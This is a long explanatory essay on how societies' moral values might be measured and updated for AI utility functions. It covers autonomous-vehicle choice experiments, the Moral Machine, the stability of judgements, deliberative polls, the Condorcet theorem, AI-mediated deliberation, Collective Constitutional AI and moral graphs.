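Suppose a car can avoid only one of two accidents. In one, it would kill a person over 80 who ran into the road without looking. In the other, it would severely injure someone of the same age on a crosswalk. Both accidents would cause severe trauma and minimal environmental damage, and the car would stay within the law in both.

| | Killing the person who ran out | Injuring the person on the crosswalk |
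|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | −0.70 | 0.45 |
| Psychological harm | −1.54 | −1.54 |
| Responsibility | 0 | −1.89 |
| Age, legality, environment | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−2.24** | **−2.98** |

The killing scores 0.74 higher, so its probability of being chosen under the model is $1/(1+e^{-0.74})$, or about 68 per cent. This omits the constants that the model adds for an option's position in the question. With them, the probability would be 74 per cent if the killing came first and 61 per cent if it came second.

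If both people were equally to blame, severe injury would score 1.15 higher than death and the model would pick it 76 per cent of the time. Only the gap between the two weights (0.45 for severe injury and −0.70 for death) affects the choice, so the positive weight for injury doesn't mean that participants liked injuries. The gap between full responsibility and none is 1.89, so blame outweighs the difference between injury and death when one person is fully responsible and the other isn't responsible at all.

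The model predicts that 68 per cent of people would choose the killing and the rest would choose the injury. But a car using the function would take the option with the higher score, so it would choose the killing every time.

Many participants might reject that verdict. In their comments, many questioned whether people who bear more responsibility should suffer worse injuries, and only 15 per cent thought that a car should always consider responsibility. Participants also frequently called it ethically problematic to favour the young, yet age strongly affected their choices. When people's principles and choices conflict, researchers who use choice modelling go by the choices. In doing so, they decide which evidence of people's values to believe.

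### Why the single weights are unreliable

Some of the weights look wrong. Speeding through a residential area, a moderate infraction, carries a penalty of 1.24 points, while briefly crossing into a bus lane, a minor one, carries 1.71. Harming a child carries a smaller penalty than harming an adult aged 20 to 49. These weights may reflect what participants felt, but there is a simpler explanation.

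Only 12 of the 30 scenarios were severe. Comparing two options in each severe scenario yields 12 percentages, from which the model has to estimate 14 gaps between levels: one each for physical and psychological harm, and three for each of the other four attributes. The only other information comes from the option of taking no action, which accounted for 3.4 per cent of responses across the whole experiment.

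With so little information, an error in one weight tends to come with a matching error in another. Suppose that all the cheap eggs in the city's survey came from caged hens and all the expensive ones from free-range hens. The choices would reveal only how residents feel about cheapness and cages combined, so a bonus of 3 for cheapness with a penalty of 1 for cages would fit them exactly as well as a bonus of 5 with a penalty of 3. But the AI's purchases could depend on which pair it used. If a farm offered eggs from caged hens fed organic feed, a feature worth 2 points, at the same price as ordinary free-range eggs, the AI would buy the caged hens' eggs if the cage penalty were 1 and the free-range eggs if it were 3.

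Statisticians detect this problem by checking whether estimates are correlated. Gros and colleagues found correlations stronger than 0.8 between 13 pairs of weights in the severe model and 30 pairs in the mild one. The weights for severe trauma and full responsibility, which both appear in the worked example, had a correlation of 0.87. Gros and colleagues interpret several of the correlations as evidence that participants linked different kinds of harm, though they say the design of the scenarios could have produced at least one. The design is the more likely cause of all of them, because a correlation between estimates describes how their errors vary together.

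The verdict in the worked example is also fragile because the weight for a blameless victim is uncertain. That weight is −1.89 with a standard error of 0.37, so a true value of about −1.16 would still be just compatible with the data. At that value, the injury would score −2.25 and the killing −2.24, practically a tie.

To reduce the correlations, the researchers removed or merged weights until each model had about 14 parameters, down from 23 and 25. These smaller models correctly predicted 63.8 per cent of choices between the two actions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The full table of weights, including those in the worked example, comes from the larger models, so the accuracy figure doesn't apply to it.

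### Disagreement and missing attributes

An accuracy of 63.8 per cent could reflect a poor model or a divided public. Gros and colleagues measured the division with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed among people with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

On Krippendorff's alpha, perfect agreement scores 1 and random answers score 0. The participants scored 0.29, well below the 0.67 that Krippendorff recommends as a minimum for even tentative conclusions. If chance alone would make two people disagree half the time, an alpha of 0.29 means that two participants disagreed about 36 per cent of the time. By a rough calculation, a function that always predicted the majority's choice would be right at most about 77 per cent of the time. The models' accuracy was about halfway between guessing and that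 maximum.

Gros and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to real differences in moral values. Some of it could instead come from individuals answering inconsistently, since alpha doesn't distinguish this from disagreement between people. Several participants said that they might choose differently if they saw the same scenario again. The questionnaire repeated at least one choice to check for this, but Gros and colleagues don't report the result. They cite participants' switching between options on 56 per cent of consecutive choices as a sign of engagement, but people choosing at random would switch about as often.

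Only 19 per cent of participants said the six attributes completely defined the car's decision-making, while 48 per cent said "maybe" and 33 per cent said no. Most of their suggestions concerned things the researchers had left out for simplicity, such as social status and damage to the car, or harm to the car's occupants. None of the six attributes measures how many people are harmed, so the function can't distinguish killing one person from killing five.

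### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from an online game with players in 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, a self-driving car was about to crash and the player chose between two outcomes. The game varied nine factors, including the number, age, sex and social status of the potential victims, and whether they were crossing legally. The number of people was one of the strongest influences on players' choices.

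Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Averaged over all other factors, they were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one. The sample was so large that this figure has very little statistical error.

The game also showed that measured values depend heavily on whom a society asks. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three groups with similar preferences. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in a largely Latin American group. Weights measured on a Dutch campus might therefore suit few other places, and Gros and colleagues propose that each country run its own experiment.

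But a huge sample doesn't correct a fault in the question. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that players appeared to want lives treated unequally because the game forced them to kill one party or the other. They asked people what policy cars should follow and included the option of treating both groups equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save many or few.

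The two formats measure different things. A player who must choose between a child and a pensioner may use age only because the game gives little other information, and may be happy for a car to ignore it. A utility function based on that choice would then give age a large weight when the player wants it to have none. Gros and colleagues' experiment has the same weakness, since taking no action isn't the same as treating two people equally.

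The utility function a survey produces also depends on whether people answer as citizens or as customers. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes earlier research by members of the Moral Machine team, in which participants thought that a car should value passengers and pedestrians equally, but would rather buy one that put its passengers first.

Other critics object to what the players preferred. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher quoted in the same article, called some of the preferences unethical, including the preference for saving dogs before criminals. Germany's official ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled out distinctions by personal features such as age, a rule that conflicts with the players' strong preference for saving the young. Awad and colleagues don't think public preferences should necessarily settle policy, but they argue that officials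 who overrule those preferences should know they are doing so and be ready to explain why.

In their earlier paper, Gros and colleagues complained that the game couldn't reveal people's reasons. Players might have spared children because children are more vulnerable or because they have lived fewer years. Separating these reasons helps with revision, because a frail pensioner should get similar protection if the reason is vulnerability, but less if it is the years already lived.

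Crashes of this kind are also rare. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* that considerations such as legality, efficiency and comfort also conflict in everyday driving. A car might face thousands of these conflicts for every life-or-death choice, so the weights for ordinary journeys could matter more in total. Gros and colleagues' mild scenarios are closer to everyday driving, although they too describe dilemmas that the car can't avoid.

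### Asking the same question twice

All of these surveys rely on the assumption that people's answers reflect lasting preferences. Boerstler and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking the same people, in ten sessions over two weeks, which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The questions stayed the same, and only the order of presentation changed. Each study had fewer than 50 participants, but the researchers considered the changes in people's answers serious enough to call them a problem for computational methods of measuring moral preferences.

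Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. The patients differed in eight respects, such as life expectancy after a transplant, number of child dependants, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which came up twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison.

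Answers varied least when nearly all the considerations favoured one patient, and more when the considerations conflicted. This is a problem for anyone writing an ethical utility function, since the function is most needed in hard cases. Someone who finds two patients equally deserving can change their answer without contradicting themselves, but then their choice is not evidence that one patient deserves the kidney more.

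Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The longer the time between two sessions, the more that person's models differed, though the effect was modest. AI models trained on individual choices made more mistakes for the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for the 147 for whom both were stable. For one type of AI model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher. In three of four tests, AI models of the unstable group also got worse as time passed after training.

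Some participants came to rely more on the consideration that mattered most to them. They may have grown tired and started taking shortcuts, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what they thought, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that people's choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and recommend collecting their reasons too.

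Moral judgements unrelated to kidneys also change over time. Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* compared judgements about dilemmas in which someone must sacrifice one person to save others with answers to two general questionnaires about morality. The judgements and both sets of answers were about equally stable, and the changes were hard to explain.

### Detecting change between rounds

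The feedback loop needs to detect when a society's values have changed. Suppose the city asks 87 residents the same question about eggs in 2030 and again in 2031, and each resident departs from their usual answer 10 per cent of the time. Even if nobody's values have changed, the chance that a resident's two answers differ is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent, so about 16 residents would appear to have changed their minds. Many of these changes would cancel out, but the share in favour of free-range eggs could still rise or fall by 9 percentage points by chance.

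Suppose that 5 per cent of residents really have changed sides. Out of every 100 residents, about 21 will give a different answer from last year. If an official interviewed those 21, only 4 of them would have changed their values.

A bigger survey reduces random error in the averages. With 10,000 residents, chance would rarely move the total by as much as 1 point. But a bigger survey doesn't correct errors that push everyone's answers in the same direction. If tired residents paid attention only to price, the weight on price would rise, and a larger sample would measure that false increase more precisely.

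Careless answers can also look like a change of values. In the logit model, doubling the randomness in people's answers halves every estimated weight, so if residents rushed through the 2031 survey and answered twice as randomly, they would appear to care half as much about everything. Choices that depend only on these weights would stay the same, because the weights keep their proportions. But if engineers add the ethical score to a separate score for cost or travel time, the ethical score would count half as much.

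The city could guard against some of this by asking a few questions twice within each round, as Keswani and colleagues did. If answers differ much more between rounds than within them, momentary noise can't fully explain the change. The city would still need to find out whether the residents had learned something, grown tired of the survey or come to care more about hens.

No one seems to have published a second round of the vehicle study, so the function for self-driving cars has been through the first step of the feedback loop but has not been updated. Gros and colleagues only planned a second round in their December 2025 paper. *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026), a doctoral thesis from January 2026 that includes the choice experiment, describes the loop as a foundation for ongoing research. TNO's *Developing moral models for AI systems* lists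 continuous evaluation and adaptation among the aims of its current research programme but reports no new round.

The results of the planned round would also be hard to interpret, because seeing the simulated car's reasons could change participants' views. In two experiments described in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), people learned new moral rules from feedback on their choices, and their preferences shifted towards those rules when following them led to utilitarian choices. Participants who approved of the car's decisions might likewise have picked up its priorities from the explanations. To find out whether participants' values had changed since the first round, the researchers would have to ask them to make the original choices again before showing them what the car had done.

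## What collective deliberation changes

Deliberation is meant to change people's views by having them exchange reasons and information before they judge, whereas an explanation that changes views in an ordinary survey contaminates the result. A city could hold such discussions before each update and take its weights from what residents think afterwards. These weights would probably differ from those produced by a poll, but whether they would be better depends on how the discussion affected residents' judgement.

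### What a poll leaves out

In the early 2000s, the American system for allocating kidneys took account of how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would give them. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older patients and ignored medical urgency. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the public consultations that followed, where everyone affected could speak. After many rounds of feedback, the designers produced an algorithm that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it, but the process took 20 years.

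Discussion can add new variables to a utility function. A poll about the old system could have changed the weights on waiting time and years gained, but it could not have added a variable that the pollsters had left out. The same is true of a choice experiment, where the researchers pick the attributes in advance.

A meeting about the egg-buying AI could add several things to a poll. A vet could correct a false belief by telling residents what happens to hens' bones in a cage. Someone who demands protection for dogs might have to explain to a neighbour why pigs are different. A parent who struggles to pay for school lunches could describe what another 10 cents a day would mean. The hens are the most affected, but somebody has to speak for them, and they can't object if that person gets it wrong.

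It is less clear that people need to meet. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites research on citizens' juries in which attitudes shifted more while people were gathering information and reflecting alone than during the formal discussion. It also cites an experiment in which people became less extreme about a policy after having to explain step by step how it would work. But people who think alone tend to collect reasons for what they already believe. According to one influential theory, human reasoning evolved for arguing with others and works badly when no one argues back.

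### The Condorcet jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting a group's judgement comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose an odd number of people, *n*, vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person has the same probability *p* of being right, and their votes are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is

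$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Condorcet's theorem is that if *p* is above one half, $P_n$ rises towards 1 as the group grows, and if *p* is below one half, it falls towards 0.

Take three residents who must decide whether caged hens suffer more than free-range hens, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, which is better than any of them alone. Larger groups magnify whatever tendency the individuals have:

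| Chance that each person is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | about 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35.2% | about 2% |

The bottom row shows the danger of voting in a society with a widespread moral blind spot. If most residents in 2030 wrongly believe that caged hens feel very little, a referendum is more likely to give the wrong answer than a resident picked at random.

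The theorem also fails when people share their errors. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that all 101 residents take their answer from the same television film, which is right 60 per cent of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently. The majority is then right about 79 per cent of the time instead of 98 per cent. Adding a million voters could not raise this above 80 per cent.

This creates a problem for deliberation, because talking can raise *p* while destroying independence. If three residents talk until they all agree, they have only one answer, which must be right more than 64.8 per cent of the time to beat a majority vote taken without discussion. For 101 residents, the agreed answer would have to be right more than 98 per cent of the time. The real threshold is lower, because even people who have never met read the same newspapers, so their votes are not fully independent.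 Still, a group that agrees more after talking has not necessarily become more reliable.

The theorem could apply to whether caged hens suffer more, which is a matter of fact, but there may be no correct answer to how much weight their suffering deserves. If there is none, nobody has a probability of being right, and a majority shows only what most people think. If there is a correct weight, the theorem helps only when people are better than chance at judging it, and no one can check that without already knowing the correct weight.

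### Deliberative polls

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, designed the deliberative poll to estimate what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue carefully. The organisers survey a random sample, give everyone balanced briefing materials, and divide them into small moderated groups. The groups prepare questions for a panel of experts, and then everyone answers the original survey again. Participants don't have to reach a verdict, so they aren't under pressure to give in.

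In 2019, more than 500 registered American voters spent a long weekend discussing five major issues at an event called America in One Room. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, compared them with a control group that only answered the survey questions. The participants' policy views moved closer across party lines, and their hostility towards the other party fell sharply.

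Fishkin's team ran a larger version online in 2021, on climate and energy, and published the results in *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*. In 104 small groups, 962 people talked by video. Software managed the queue of speakers, limited each turn to 45 seconds and prompted people who stayed silent. Another 661 people formed the control group. The participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. A majority of Republicans came to support serious action to cut greenhouse gases, while Democrats became more supportive of a new generation of nuclear power stations. Members of both parties moved away from their party's usual positions, so they were probably not just following party cues.

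These designs show that briefing materials, experts and discussion together change opinions, but they don't show which of the three is responsible. The control group had none of these, so a comparison with it can't separate the effect of talking from the effect of reading. A shift in one direction also doesn't prove that judgement improved. The stronger arguments may have been on that side, or the briefing materials may have favoured it in a way the organisers didn't notice. A second team could test for such bias by writing its own briefing for a fresh sample.

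The changes in opinion also fade. The teaching site PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports that participants in America in One Room became more moderate in the short run but "ultimately went back to their old views". In a later deliberative poll on democratic reform, Republican support for online voter registration rose from 30 to 48 per cent over the weekend, then fell to 38 per cent three months later. The effects on behaviour lasted longer. Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* reports large effects on turnout and voting nearly a year after the 2019 America in One Room event, mostly among people who had come to follow politics more closely.

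A city that updates its function therefore has to choose when to ask participants for their weights. If it asks on Sunday evening, the AI may spend the next year acting on values that participants held for only a few weeks. Waiting a year would give more stable answers, but by then people may have forgotten what the vet told them. The survey figures don't show whether residents returned to their old view because they forgot a fact, which repeats the original mistake, or because they decided that the weekend's arguments were weak, which corrects a new one.

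Averages can also hide changes within the group. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) examine two online deliberative polls covering 32 countries and ask whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom or moves everyone in parallel. They use Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of people before and after deliberation and is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped. If every resident raises the weight on hen welfare by 0.1, tau is 1, because their order from least to most concerned is unchanged. If some raise it a lot and others lower it, so that their order changes, tau falls. One would expect parallel movement if everyone had reacted to the same new fact, but also if everyone had reacted to the same slanted briefing.

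### When like-minded people talk

An older line of research found that when members of a group already lean one way, discussion tends to move them further that way, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested this with 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, which widened the gap between the cities. Members of each group also agreed with each other more after the discussion.

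One explanation is that group members hear more arguments for the view they already share. Five residents who all prefer cheap eggs might each know three arguments for them that the others haven't heard, while all five know the same single argument for hen welfare. After an hour of discussion, each would have heard fifteen arguments for cheap eggs and one for hen welfare. They may all have reasoned sensibly from what they heard. Another explanation is that people want the group to think well of them, and shift once they see where it stands.

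The Colorado results and Fishkin's are compatible because the groups were different. Fishkin mixes people of opposing views, supplies arguments for both sides and asks for no joint decision. But random mixing works less well when most of a society shares one view. If 80 per cent of residents don't care about hens, about one in nine random groups of ten will contain nobody who does (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), and most of the others will contain only one, two or three people who do. A society most needs to find the prejudices that nearly everyone shares, but random groups are least likely to include anyone who will challenge those.

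Li and colleagues tested a chatbot that helps people reflect before a discussion. They tried to place at least one supporter and one opponent in every group of three, but so many of their recruits took the same side on public broadcasting that 53 per cent of the groups discussing it had no disagreement. The chatbot improved the quality of the discussions mainly in groups that had members on both sides.

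### The Habermas Machine

A deliberative poll leaves people with separate opinions. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator that tries to write a statement a whole group can endorse. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that agreement would emerge among rational people deliberating under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain. A round took about 15 minutes:

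1. Up to five people each write a private opinion, averaging 65 words, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The machine repeats this to produce several statements.
3. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
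4. Each person writes a private criticism of the favourite. The machine drafts revised statements in response, and the participants rank those too.
5. The participants choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The participants never talk to each other. They see one another's views only through the machine's summary.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers made one member of each of 75 groups the mediator, with some training and a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length (126 words against 105). Outside raters found them clearer, more informative and more logical. The human mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine could replace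 an experienced mediator.

The participants' views also moved closer together. The study measured agreement as the percentage on the larger side of an issue minus the percentage on the smaller side, so a group split four to one scores 60 and one split three to two scores 20. The score rose by about 8 points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five can shift it by 40, so the average rise is equivalent to one person changing sides in every five groups. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 23 to 39 per cent. When people only read each other's opinions, without a mediator, their views did not converge. An exploratory analysis found a similar convergence where the human mediator had written the better-liked statement, which suggests that the effect comes from mediation in general and not from the AI in particular.

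Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. On five of nine questions, there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. The researchers tested whether a slant in the machine's statements had caused the shifts, and found no significant relationship between the two. But the estimate was positive and imprecise, so the slant could still have had a modest effect.

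Minorities were fairly well represented. They made up 29 per cent of the divided groups on average, and the initial statements gave their opinions a weight of 29 per cent. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 36 per cent. This may not carry over to larger groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested several AI models on summarising 1,000 opinions at a time and found that every model represented minority views less well than the rest.

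Political theorists have mostly objected to the machine's aim. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that it puts too much value on agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions in private. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement it produces. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the argument, Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to reach consensus. Tessler and colleagues anticipated some of this and answered that a group statement can also record a settled disagreement. That would help the city, which could learn from a statement like "we agree that beak-cutting is wrong but not about the price of eggs" which part of the function to leave open.

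The experiments also involved paid volunteers with nothing at stake. In their 2026 review, Tessler and colleagues warn that the machine was designed on the assumption that people give their sincere opinions, and that participants might learn to manipulate it. An egg producer's employees, for example, would have a strong reason to do so. Other people, especially those sceptical of AI, may stay away, and the assembly would then no longer represent the public. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if it was run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology.

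### Better judgement or smoother wording?

A mediator that aims for endorsement can succeed by being vague. "Schools should buy eggs that are affordable and humane" would please nearly everyone in the city, but it is compatible with almost any weight on hen welfare. For this reason, *Agora* (2026), a program that teaches people to find consensus, scores a statement's quality separately from its support. Its example of a popular but poor statement is that wages should be fair. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports that one version of the Habermas Machine, built by prompting a language model without further training, answered a question about whether this is a golden age of democracy by acknowledging that the idea is "complex and contentious". In their review, Tessler and colleagues accept that short, bland statements could become a problem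 in large groups.

But smooth wording can't explain all the 2024 results. The researchers measured agreement by asking people about the same proposition, such as "taxes are too high", before and after deliberation, not by counting who liked the machine's text. Some people therefore did change their minds. The criticisms also improved the statements. In a further experiment, participants wrote criticisms and then ranked new statements, some drafted with the criticisms and some without. They ranked the statements drafted with the criticisms higher, so their preference wasn't just a reward for their own effort.

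The experiments don't show that anyone's judgement improved. The virtual assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding stage, and the machine can't check facts. If five residents all believe that caged hens feel nothing, its statement will repeat their mistake, however clear, fair and well organised it is. Questions about prisons and asylum also have no established correct answers, so nobody could score whether people had moved towards them.

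Even on a task with correct answers, a group can reach agreement without becoming more accurate. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared human groups with simulated groups of AI agents that started from the same people's beliefs. Of the human groups, 41 per cent became more accurate through discussion and 24 per cent reached full consensus. Slightly more of the simulated groups became more accurate, but far more reached full consensus, so judging them by consensus would greatly overestimate how much they had learned. This matters for proposals such as *Habermolt* (2026), in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf to save them time, because the representatives might reach an agreement while the people they represent learn nothing about the issue.

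Li and colleagues used a measure that doesn't depend on agreement alone. They put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an irrelevant video. A language model then scored every relevant message in the discussion on criteria such as how well people justified their claims and how they treated counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, so the average chatbot group did better than about 62 per cent of the video groups. The chatbot groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those that had answered questions in writing.

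This is better evidence, because giving reasons and answering objections should make judgement more reliable. But it is still evidence about the conversation rather than the conclusion, and part of the score rewards efforts to build consensus. A city could get closer to testing the conclusion by adding factual questions to its survey, such as how many hens die each year under each farming system, and checking the answers against farm records. If residents' estimates became more accurate during the deliberation, and those who learned the most also changed their weights the most, there would be some reason to consider the new weights a correction. If the weights changed but the estimates didn't, the city would have to look for another explanation for the change.

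### Collective Constitutional AI

The Habermas Machine produces a statement for people to read. Collective Constitutional AI goes further by training a model on what the public wrote. Anthropic, which usually writes the principles for its models itself, developed the method with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024) invited about 1,000 American adults to say what rules an AI should follow. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

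The researchers kept the statements with broad support, merged those that repeated each other, and rewrote them as principles. They then trained one model on this public constitution and another on a constitution written by Anthropic. The two documents overlapped by about half. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other on a standard test, across nine categories such as age and disability, and did equally well in language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

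The model's lower bias is an improvement by a stated standard, and it can't be explained by participants liking their own work. But the study didn't test whether taking part improved anyone's judgement, and there is little reason to think it did. There was no briefing or expert, Polis doesn't let people reply to each other, and the average participant voted on about 34 statements, 3 per cent of the total. The participants were closer to voters in a very long referendum than to a jury, so the method mainly tracks opinion.

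Later writers have questioned both how the principles are chosen and how well the model follows them. The legal analysis *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the public model's performance as a sign that alignment could be more democratic, but points out that principles favoured by most participants would govern everyone else. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate such constitutions, noted that no one had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. Training on a principle about kindness to animals might, for example, slightly reduce the model's age bias without making it kinder to animals.

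Selecting proposals for broad support also excludes the disputed ones. Participants proposed that an AI should put the common good above individual rights, and also the reverse, but neither proposal made it into the constitution because the two main camps of opinion disagreed about them. A constitution for the school kitchens would probably require healthy food and honest suppliers, but omit how hens should be treated if residents were split over it. The AI would still have to buy one kind of egg or the other, and its choice would depend on the attitude it had acquired from the rest of its training.

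### Moral graphs

Moral graph elicitation deals with disagreement by having people judge which of two values is wiser. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) introduced the method and reported a trial in which 500 Americans answered deliberately divisive questions, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone considering an abortion.

First, a chatbot interviews each participant about what they would pay attention to in that situation, and condenses the answer into a "values card". Participants then read about someone who used to act on one card and now acts on another, and say whether that person has become wiser. When participants agree that one value is wiser than another, an arrow links the less wise value to the wiser one for that situation only. These arrows form the moral graph, and the AI should follow the values they lead to.

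In the egg case, one resident's card might be about finding the price that lets every child eat, and another's about noticing whom a low price harms, whether a farm worker or a hen. If most residents think that someone who moved from the first to the second had grown wiser, the graph gets an arrow in that direction. The city learns more from this arrow than it would from a rise in the weight from 0.2 to 0.5, because the arrow records that people endorse the change.

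In the trial, 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and the same share thought the final graph was fair, even if it hadn't ranked their own value as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although the researchers hadn't named these people as experts. This is encouraging, since one would expect it if participants were recognising insight. But feeling represented is a form of satisfaction, and the Habermas Machine showed that a well-designed process can produce a lot of satisfaction.

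*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the method's developers, argues that this kind of structure is necessary. It compares the structure with utility functions and with constitutions written in ordinary text. A utility function records the abolition of slavery as a shift in preferences, without showing that it was progress, while plain text leaves an AI to interpret slogans. The paper calls for models of value that can distinguish a change people would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. It describes its alternative as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

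Its main weakness is that the people asked judge what counts as "wiser". Most people think they have learned from life, so they may call almost any later value wiser than an earlier one, especially when it comes with a story about someone changing their mind. A society that was growing callous could sincerely describe its new indifference to hens as realism. The arrows would then point towards indifference, and nothing in the graph would reveal the mistake. The graph also doesn't supply numbers, so the city can't learn from an arrow towards "notice who pays" whether the weight on welfare should be 0.41 or 0.9. Arrows drawn from different people's judgements could also run in a circle.

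Moral graphs could still help when the changes of opinion produced by a deliberative poll fade. Suppose a resident gives hen welfare a weight of 0.5 after the weekend and 0.3 a year later. The city could ask whether they still think that someone who came to notice who pays became wiser. If they do, they have slipped by their own standard, and the city has a reason to use 0.5. If they don't, they have reconsidered, and the city should use 0.3.

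## How technology might improve moral judgement

When a group deliberates, it is limited to what its members know and can imagine. Aliman and Kester want to use technology to extend both, which they expect to lead to an "ethical enhancement" of society. Their idea is part of a wider debate about moral enhancement, which means deliberately improving people's moral judgement or motivation by technical or biomedical means. For example, before the city next updates its egg-buying AI, it could put residents inside a simulated barn, lend them an AI adviser or, one day, offer them a drug.

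### Simulating the future

People who judge a future policy have to guess how it would feel to live with it, and psychologists have found that they often guess badly. They tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them, partly because they picture the event and forget the rest of their lives. Memory can also distort how people judge past experiences. In 1993, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had volunteers hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds, and in another trial for 60 seconds plus 30 more while the water warmed by a degree. Most chose to repeat the longer trial because it ended less painfully, even though it involved more pain in total.

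Kahneman distinguished several things that "utility" can mean. Decision utility is what people's choices reveal, predicted utility is what they expect to feel, and instant utility is how good or bad they feel at a given moment. Aliman and Kester would prefer to build ethical utility functions from instant utility, but nobody can measure it for an event that hasn't happened. Their answer is the preemptive simulation. People go through the event in advance, in a film, an audio story or virtual reality (VR), while researchers record how pleasant or unpleasant they feel from moment to moment. Equation 3 of *Requisite Variety* adds up the recordings:

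$$U_{\text{sim}} \approx \int_{t_0}^{T} I_1(t)\,dt + \int_{t_0}^{T} I_2(t)\,dt + \dots + \int_{t_0}^{T} I_N(t)\,dt$$

Here $U_{\text{sim}}$ is the total for the simulated event, $I_n(t)$ is how pleasant or unpleasant the experience is for person $n$ at time $t$, the simulation runs from $t_0$ to $T$, and $N$ people take part. Aliman and Kester suggest using the total to check a utility function before an AI acts on it.

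The total depends heavily on how someone edits the simulation. Suppose the city makes a ten-minute film about cage eggs, with eight minutes of children enjoying cheap lunches and two minutes of hens in cages. A resident feels +3 per minute during the lunches and −5 per minute during the cages, so the total is 8 × 3 − 2 × 5 = 14. If the editor gives each subject five minutes, the total becomes 15 − 25 = −10. The farms, the lunches and the resident's feelings about each are the same in both versions.

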